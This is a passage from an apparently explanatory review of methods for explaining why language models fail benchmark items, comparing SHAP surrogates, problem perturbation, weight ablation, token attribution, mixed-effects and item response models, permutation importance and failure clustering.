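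The best remedy is to raise the limit and run the items again. If that costs too much, an analyst can fit one surrogate to predict whether the model gave an answer and another to predict whether its answer was right. The second surrogate could hide a real effect of length, because it leaves out the cut-off runs and the items that a model finishes are probably the easier ones.

Scoring errors can be just as large. Yang and Hou asked three language models to re-examine 164 MATH answers that the automatic scorer had rejected, 24 from Qwen and 140 from DeepSeek. All three judges accepted 118 of them. Before this check, the DeepSeek models scored 7.9 percentage points lower than the Qwen models at the 2,048-token limit, and afterwards they scored 6.9 points higher. The two families weren't checked equally, since the judges saw 93% of DeepSeek's zero scores at that limit and only 31% of Qwen's.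 But even if all 24 Qwen answers were among those accepted, the scorer had rejected at least 94 correct answers from DeepSeek. If answers to some kinds of question are harder for a scorer to match with the reference, a surrogate will learn to predict the scorer's mistakes, and SHAP will attribute those mistakes to the features of those questions.

### Changing the structure of a problem

Deliberately changing a problem's logical structure comes closer to testing reasoning than measuring the length of existing items does. In *X-RAY*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems into code, changes one part of the structure, and uses a solver to confirm that the new problem has exactly one answer. The system then gives language models many versions of the problem with different numbers.

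Some changes to a problem only add a condition. One problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. Gao and colleagues added the condition that the digits must sum to a prime number, and then that the digits must never decrease from left to right. OpenAI's o4-mini stayed accurate throughout, while GPT-4o's accuracy was erratic but did not collapse when the second condition was added. Other changes alter the problem's form, such as adding a third kind of stamp to a puzzle about which stamps can make up every amount from 1 to 100 cents. Both models became less accurate as more of the puzzle's quantities varied, and GPT-4o declined much faster. Gao and colleagues conclude that models cope better with extra conditions than with changes of form. However, the two examples use different problems, so other differences between those problems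 could contribute to the contrast.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss failures that appear when the problems are altered. All eight models scored between 97% and 99% on the original GSM8K problems but between 66% and 81% on the altered ones. GPT-4o and o4-mini were about one percentage point apart on the original problems and 14 points apart on the altered ones. A surrogate fitted to the original results would have had hardly any failures to learn from.

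*X-RAY* also sorts problems by reasoning depth and expression complexity, and reports that accuracy falls sharply when both are high. It describes the interaction as multiplicative, with a joint difficulty far greater than the sum of the two. Errors accumulating over steps would produce the same pattern. Suppose complex expressions lower a model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%. Accuracy then drops by 9 points on ten-step problems, from 90% to 82%, and by 23 points on hundred-step problems, from 37% to 13%. Depth and complexity interact strongly when accuracy is measured in percentage points, even though complexity lowers the success rate equally at every step. The axes of these charts also come from solver programs, and Verma's satisfiability problems showed that problems that are hard for a solver need not be hard for a language model.

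Gao and colleagues then read 100 wrong answers from each of two models:

| Type of error | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right method, wrong arithmetic | 34% | 17% |
| Broken chain of reasoning | 34% | 51% |
| Invented condition | 27% | 18% |
| No conclusion reached | not listed separately | 10% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

About a third of o4-mini's errors were slips in calculation, which a SHAP value for "reasoning depth" would count together with failures of logic. The exact shares may be imprecise, because o4-mini's outputs in the main experiment averaged only 24 to 74 tokens, depending on the subject, and readers may have had little visible reasoning to classify.

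### Evidence from inside the model

If researchers have access to a model's internal weights, they can test a benchmark's label in another way: by damaging the part of the model that seems to support an ability. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts. Ten experts who looked at a sample matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, the researchers estimated which weights mattered most for answering its questions, set the top 1.024% of them to zero (leaving out the attention layers), and ran ten benchmarks on the damaged model. Their score for how much benchmark b depends on ability a is

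$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{P_b(\text{original}) - P_b(\text{damaged})}{P_b(\text{original}) - P_b(\text{chance})}$$

where P is the share of correct answers. A score of 1 means that the damage reduced the model to guessing, and 0 means that it made no difference.

Llama 3.1 8B's performance on LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, depended most on the weights for temporal reasoning and common sense, and only modestly on those for deduction. Its performance on GSM8K depended more on the weights for factual recall and for understanding how things in a passage relate than on those for quantitative reasoning. So a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which weights a model needs for it, and a surrogate's feature called "deductive steps" could easily track something other than deduction.

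But the effects are small. Damaging the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, a score of 0.04, while damaging those for recalling details of a passage lowered it to 73.5%. The two results differ by 0.7 points, or about nine of the benchmark's roughly 1,300 test problems. The weights may also serve more than one purpose. All ten sets of questions offer four options, so weights that help with multiple-choice questions in general could appear under every ability.

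Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked at single failures instead. They found the first token at which a response went wrong and looked for a replacement that would correct the response. They then traced the model's preference for the wrong token back through its layers to the words of the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model used a comma anyway. The word "commas" did not reduce that model's preference for the comma, whereas it clearly did in a larger model.

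Across four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. This is closer to an explanation than a SHAP value for "number of instructions", because it describes the model's own computation. In a further test, masking about two of the most influential prompt tokens was enough to change the model's choice, so the tracing finds words that affect that choice.

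The method covers only some failures, though. Of the 926 that Tan and colleagues collected, about 196 had a single wrong token with a suitable replacement, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across benchmarks. Arguments about step count concern errors that build up over many steps, which rarely have such a token. Many of the usable mathematics failures also remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the 20th power after "1.4" and preferred 0 to the correct 1. Explaining this error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

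### One model, one scaffold and one date

An attribution profile describes one language model at one date, running in one scaffold (the program that supplies its prompts, tools and limits). Changing any of these can change which features matter. In the test with running totals, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. On a benchmark whose items have up to a hundred steps, step count might separate R1's successes from its failures, but it would show little effect for GPT-5, which would solve almost all the items, or for DeepSeek-V3, which would solve almost none.

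Tan and colleagues followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through successive training stages and found that the influence of different parts of the prompt shifted most early in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses.

Kim and colleagues argue that ability profiles are broadly consistent across three models of similar size, because their similarity scores all lie between 0.53 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.64. But the midpoint of the scale is a weak benchmark, because with their formula, two unrelated profiles made of evenly spread random numbers would typically score around 0.8. The scores therefore don't show that a profile measured on Llama would hold for Qwen or Mistral.

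### From "predicts failure here" to "lacks this ability"

Failing an item is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve it. When asked a physics question in *X-RAY* directly, GPT-5 wrongly gave two colliding pucks impulses of different sizes, although conservation of momentum requires them to be equal and opposite. GPT-4o answered every part correctly when Gao and colleagues divided the same question into twelve small steps. Dividing the question also supplied the plan, so the result shows that GPT-4o can do each step, but not that it could have found the steps itself. Similarly, the grid of set-membership questions by Hergert and colleagues shows that wording affects accuracy, but doesn't show that a model fails to understand sets.

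The evidence a claim needs grows with its strength. For step count, the claims run from weakest to strongest:

1. "More steps predict failure on this benchmark." The surrogate has to beat simple baselines on held-out items, and step count has to keep its place when the analyst changes the random seed or resamples the items.
2. "More steps predict failure on other benchmarks." The surrogate also has to predict well on whole benchmarks that were not in its training data.
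3. "The model gives more wrong answers when there are more steps." The analyst has to separate wrong answers from unfinished ones and check the scoring.
4. "Adding steps makes the model fail." This takes items that differ only in their number of steps, or data on every confounder.
5. "The model gets worse at each step as the number of steps grows." Success has to fall faster than a constant error rate predicts, and records of individual steps should show where the errors begin.
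6. "The model can handle this much reasoning, but not more." This calls for a validated scale of reasoning demand and several kinds of task. Their items have to cover a wide range of levels while knowledge, volume and the other demands stay roughly constant.
7. "The model lacks this ability." The model has to fail even on easy items that need the ability, with a generous output limit, under varied prompts and scaffolds, and with help on everything else the items require. Evidence from inside the model would strengthen the case, while repeated success on new items that it could not have guessed would refute it.

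## Comparison with regression, item response models and feature removal

An ordinary regression is enough to show that more steps predict failure. If the surrogate is linear, SHAP adds very little to the regression. Each SHAP value is a coefficient times the item's distance from the average on that feature, so anyone with the coefficients and the data can draw the beeswarm plot.

A regression table also gives a confidence interval for each coefficient, which the plot lacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested language models on facts about wild species. It estimates that the odds of a correct answer were 180 times as high for questions about a species' classification as for questions about its extinction-risk category. The 95% interval runs from 115 to 281, so the difference is very large even at the low end.

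SHAP becomes useful when a flexible surrogate predicts clearly better than a linear one. That was true in the software study but not in the Codewars study, where a linear surrogate did as well as XGBoost. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap than in the software study. Averaged over their 15 language models, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.801 on familiar data and random forests reached 0.838. On new benchmarks, the averages were 0.710 and 0.747, and the AUCs for OpenAI's o1 were 0.607 and 0.710. The forests' extra flexibility helped on new benchmarks too, unlike in Krsteski and Meyer's data, where linear regression did best.

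Regressions can include curves and interactions, but the analyst has to specify them. With 54 features, there are 1,431 possible pairs. A tree model fits the useful ones automatically, and the analyst then needs a method such as SHAP to identify them.

### Coefficients and Shapley values for 8,192 prompts

Lauziere and colleagues compared regression coefficients with Shapley values. They gave two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the question "3+2=" with different text in front of it. The text could include one of seven instructions or none, and any subset of ten solved examples, five of which were wrong. Both models received all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. The score was the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by the same probability for the question alone.

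A regression with one coefficient for each of the 17 components explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. All five wrong examples lowered both models' scores. The instructions had less consistent effects. For example, "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 but raised Mistral's by 0.05.

The coefficients had a correlation of 0.969 with the Shapley values for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS. The two methods were bound to agree closely because, with every combination present, a coefficient is the average change in score from adding a component, and a Shapley value averages the same changes with different weights. Lauziere and colleagues take the agreement as validation of their regression, but it shows instead that the difference in weights had little effect here.

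The regression doesn't show that the components act separately. The bare question has a score of 1 by definition, but the regression predicts 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. Adding interactions among the examples raised the explained variation to 86% for Mistral but only to 78% for GPT-OSS. Most of the selected interactions between two wrong examples were positive, so a second wrong example usually did less harm than it would have done alone. The regressions left out interactions between instructions and examples, which may explain some of GPT-OSS's remaining variation.

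The paper's p-values are also hard to interpret because their calculation assumes that the regression's errors are random noise. The researchers had run every possible prompt and recorded the models' exact probabilities, so the errors come from interactions that the formula omits.

### Random effects for items and models

A confidence interval can be far too narrow if the regression treats related scores as independent. Suppose 16 language models answer the same 100 items, giving 1,600 scores but only 100 item lengths. One unusually hard long item can lower all 16 models' scores. In the worst case, an ordinary regression's interval for length would be a quarter as wide as it should be. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of how prompt format affects answers to questions about images, rejects ordinary regression for this reason.

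A mixed-effects regression adds a random effect for each item and each language model:

$$\text{log-odds}_{im} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + u_i + s_m$$

Here x_ik is feature k of item i, u_i is how much easier the item is than its features predict, and s_m is the strength of model m. The regression assumes that each set of random effects is normally distributed around zero, and estimates its standard deviation. In the species study, the standard deviation for species was 0.356 in log-odds. A species one standard deviation easier than average therefore had 43% higher odds of a correct answer, a small effect compared with the 180-fold difference between kinds of question.

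The random effects should match the repetition in the data. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which tests search systems, includes a random effect for each data set and another for each query within it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes one for each prompt, because it ran the same prompts several times under different conditions. It also corrects its main results for the number of tests. A table of 54 features needs this correction, since two or three irrelevant features would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

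Random effects don't remove confounding, because the regression assumes that an item's unmeasured difficulty is unrelated to its features. The problem is less serious for properties that vary between answers to the same question, which an item's length does not. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studies properties of a model's written reasoning and includes a random effect for each question, so its estimates can draw on differences between answers to the same question.

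The method also needs several scores per item. With only one run of one language model, the regression can't separate an item's difficulty from chance errors.

### Item response models with explained difficulty

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with exams, where many people answer the same questions. In item response theory, the chance of success depends on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. An explanatory item response model also breaks the difficulty down into features:

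$$P(\text{success}_{im}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i), \qquad b_i = b_0 + \sum_k \gamma_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, θ_m is the ability of model m, and b_i is the difficulty of item i. Each γ_k is the weight of a feature, and the residual ε_i is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. This model is the mixed-effects regression with different names and some signs reversed. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, which had no residual, to the general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004.

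*Agent psychometrics* applies an item response model to coding agents in two stages. The first estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the agents' results alone. The second fits a linear regression that predicts the difficulties from features, including a language model's ratings of each task on criteria such as the complexity of the required fix. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached an AUC of 0.841. Using only each agent's average success rate gave 0.718, and using difficulties estimated from the tasks' own results gave 0.945, so the features closed a little over half of the gap.

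The model also splits each agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold. Using their sum as the agent's ability, it predicted the results of language model and scaffold pairings missing from the training data with an AUC of 0.930. A surrogate fitted to one agent can't separate the effects of a weak scaffold from those of a weak language model.

The residual can help identify tasks that need a closer look. Krsteski and Meyer calculated it for two tasks discussed in an OpenAI audit. The Django task with missing information was much harder than predicted from its features. Another Django task, which the audit gave as an example of contamination (a model having seen the solution in training), was easier than predicted, with a predicted difficulty of 0.05 and an actual one of −0.51. Both residuals have the expected sign, but the tasks came from an existing list,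 so they don't show how many faults the method would find on its own.

The main weakness of item response models is that they rank all language models in a single order. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with higher ability must have a higher predicted chance of success on every item. This remains true in the common extension that lets ability matter more for some items than for others. The BEAR-Bench results don't fit this pattern, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on business pages and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on scientific ones. LSIRM gives each model and item a position on a map and uses the distance between them to adjust the prediction. The map's directions aren't named, so someone still has to interpret the positions.

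Zhou and colleagues add that the estimates depend on which models were tested. This dependence matters more for AI than for exams, because each new generation of models changes the population.

### Shuffling a feature or retraining without it

Permutation importance, which Zhou and colleagues used to rank their features, shuffles a feature's values to measure how much the surrogate's accuracy depends on that feature. Retraining the surrogate without the feature instead shows whether the feature contains information that the others lack.

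The methods' results differ most when two features are perfectly correlated, as in the earlier benchmark, whose puzzles were either long and deep or short and shallow. If there are equal numbers of each kind, and the model solves 30% of the long, deep puzzles and 90% of the short, shallow ones, the best possible surrogate has an AUC of 0.81, whether it uses length, depth or both.

| Measure | Surrogate that uses only depth | Surrogate that uses both equally |
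|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | Length 0, depth 0.30 | 0.15 each |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.15 each | 0.15 each |
| AUC lost by shuffling one feature | Length 0, depth 0.31 | 0.08 each |
| AUC lost by retraining without one feature | 0 for either | 0 for either |
| AUC lost by retraining without both | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Retraining the surrogate without length doesn't worsen its predictions, because it can use depth instead, and the reverse is also true. An analyst who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the surrogate predicts no better than chance without either. Permutation importance also understates the two features, but by less. In the surrogate that uses both, the losses from shuffling each one add up to 0.16, about half of what the features contribute together. Shuffling also creates short, deep puzzles, which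 this benchmark doesn't contain, so permutation importance, like interventional SHAP, depends on untested predictions.

*Agent psychometrics* shows the same pattern in real data. Its ratings draw on the problem statement, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out any one of the last three lowered the AUC from 0.845 to between 0.833 and 0.840, but leaving out all three lowered it to 0.786. On GSO, a benchmark for making software faster, leaving out the solution alone lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728, so the other sources couldn't replace it there. The researchers caution that these results are predictive, so they don't show whether the tests and solution make a task hard or only reveal difficulty already in the problem statement.

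If there are only a few groups of features, an analyst can retrain the surrogate on every combination of groups and use the Shapley formula to divide the AUC among them. Al-Haque and Johnson published the AUCs for all seven combinations of their three groups. With all three, the AUC is 0.363 above 0.5, of which the formula assigns 0.169 to the patch, 0.160 to the repository and 0.034 to the prompt. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these shares measure how much each group contributes to the surrogates' performance on test tasks. But almost all of the prompt's share comes from the orderings in which it is added first. The prompt features add only 0.002 when the other two groups are already included, so the separate AUCs are more informative here than the Shapley values.

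### Accumulated local effects and characteristic curves

An accumulated local effects plot shows how a surrogate's prediction changes along the range of one feature. The analyst divides the range into short intervals. For puzzles with 20 to 25 clues, for example, the software sets the number of clues to 20 and then to 25, keeps the other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. The curve is the running total of these averages across the intervals.

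Because each puzzle's feature value changes only slightly, the surrogate never has to predict success on a two-word puzzle with forty clues. This advantage disappears for yes/no features, where the smallest possible step is the whole range. The curve is also an average, so it can hide that a feature helps on some items and hurts on others, and intervals with few items make it unreliable. Even if length and depth always vary together, the curve for length is flat when the surrogate happens to use only depth.

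Zhou and colleagues' characteristic curves use the language model's actual scores instead of a surrogate's predictions. Each curve shows the share of correct answers at levels 1 to 5 of one demand. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take about 600 trillion items, so they limit the other demands instead. For example, they keep an item at level 3 of logical reasoning only if none of its other demands is above 3. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the five points and derive the model's ability score from the area under it.

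This rule excludes items on which another demand is higher, but it doesn't hold the other demands constant. At level 1 of reasoning, no other demand can exceed 1, while at level 4 the others can go up to 4. The curve for reasoning could therefore fall because knowledge demands rise with reasoning demands, even if reasoning had no effect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in their collection. They assume that accuracy falls to zero by level 20, so an ability score above 5 is an extrapolation.

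To see how much the scores can predict, they combined each model's abilities with each item's demands in a fixed formula, without training a surrogate. The best version had an average AUC of 0.757, well below the random forests' 0.838 and only a little above the 0.729 from GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. The advantage of the curves is that they put a model's ability on the same scale as the demands and don't depend on which other models were tested.

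### Grouping failures before naming them

All these methods start from features that somebody chose. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead grouped tasks mainly by which language models failed them, and to a small extent by their wording. It took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with the results of 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. A clustering program sorted these into 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each group from five examples.

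The groups helped to test new models on fewer tasks. Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups from the others, and used a sample of 50 tasks to rank the groups by how badly the left-out model did on them. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.81 when the sample covered every group, 0.64 when it was spread over the benchmarks, and 0.34 when it was random. With 100 tasks, spreading the sample over the benchmarks worked about as well as covering every group.

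The groups are not distinct. Their separation score is 0.12, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Saban shows that the score falls below zero when he shuffles the results but keeps the groups. This is weak evidence that the groups are real, because the program chose them to fit the unshuffled results. Twelve of the models also had no results for three of the benchmarks, and he filled the gaps with averages.

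The names are guesses about what the tasks have in common, so they need the same checks as any other feature. An analyst could still use them to find properties nobody had thought to measure, then label those properties and add them to a surrogate.

### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does a feature go with failure, and how certain is the estimate? | Logistic regression, with random effects if items or models repeat | Misses curves and interactions that nobody specified |
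| Which tasks are harder than their features suggest? | Explanatory item response model | Puts all language models in one order |
| Why did the surrogate predict failure on this item? | SHAP | Depends on the background data and on how correlated features share credit |
| How much does the surrogate's accuracy depend on a feature? | Permutation importance | Creates unrealistic items and understates features that share information |
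| Does a feature add information that the others lack? | Retraining without it | Misses features that can replace each other, unless the analyst removes them together |
| Does the prediction rise, fall or bend along a feature's range? | Accumulated local effects plot | Averages over interactions |
| How high a demand can a language model meet? | Characteristic curves | Other demands can rise along with the one on the axis |
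| Do failures form groups that nobody has named? | Clustering by which models fail | The groups may overlap, and their names are guesses |
| Would changing a prompt component change the score? | Running every combination, then regression | Covers only the components and questions tested |
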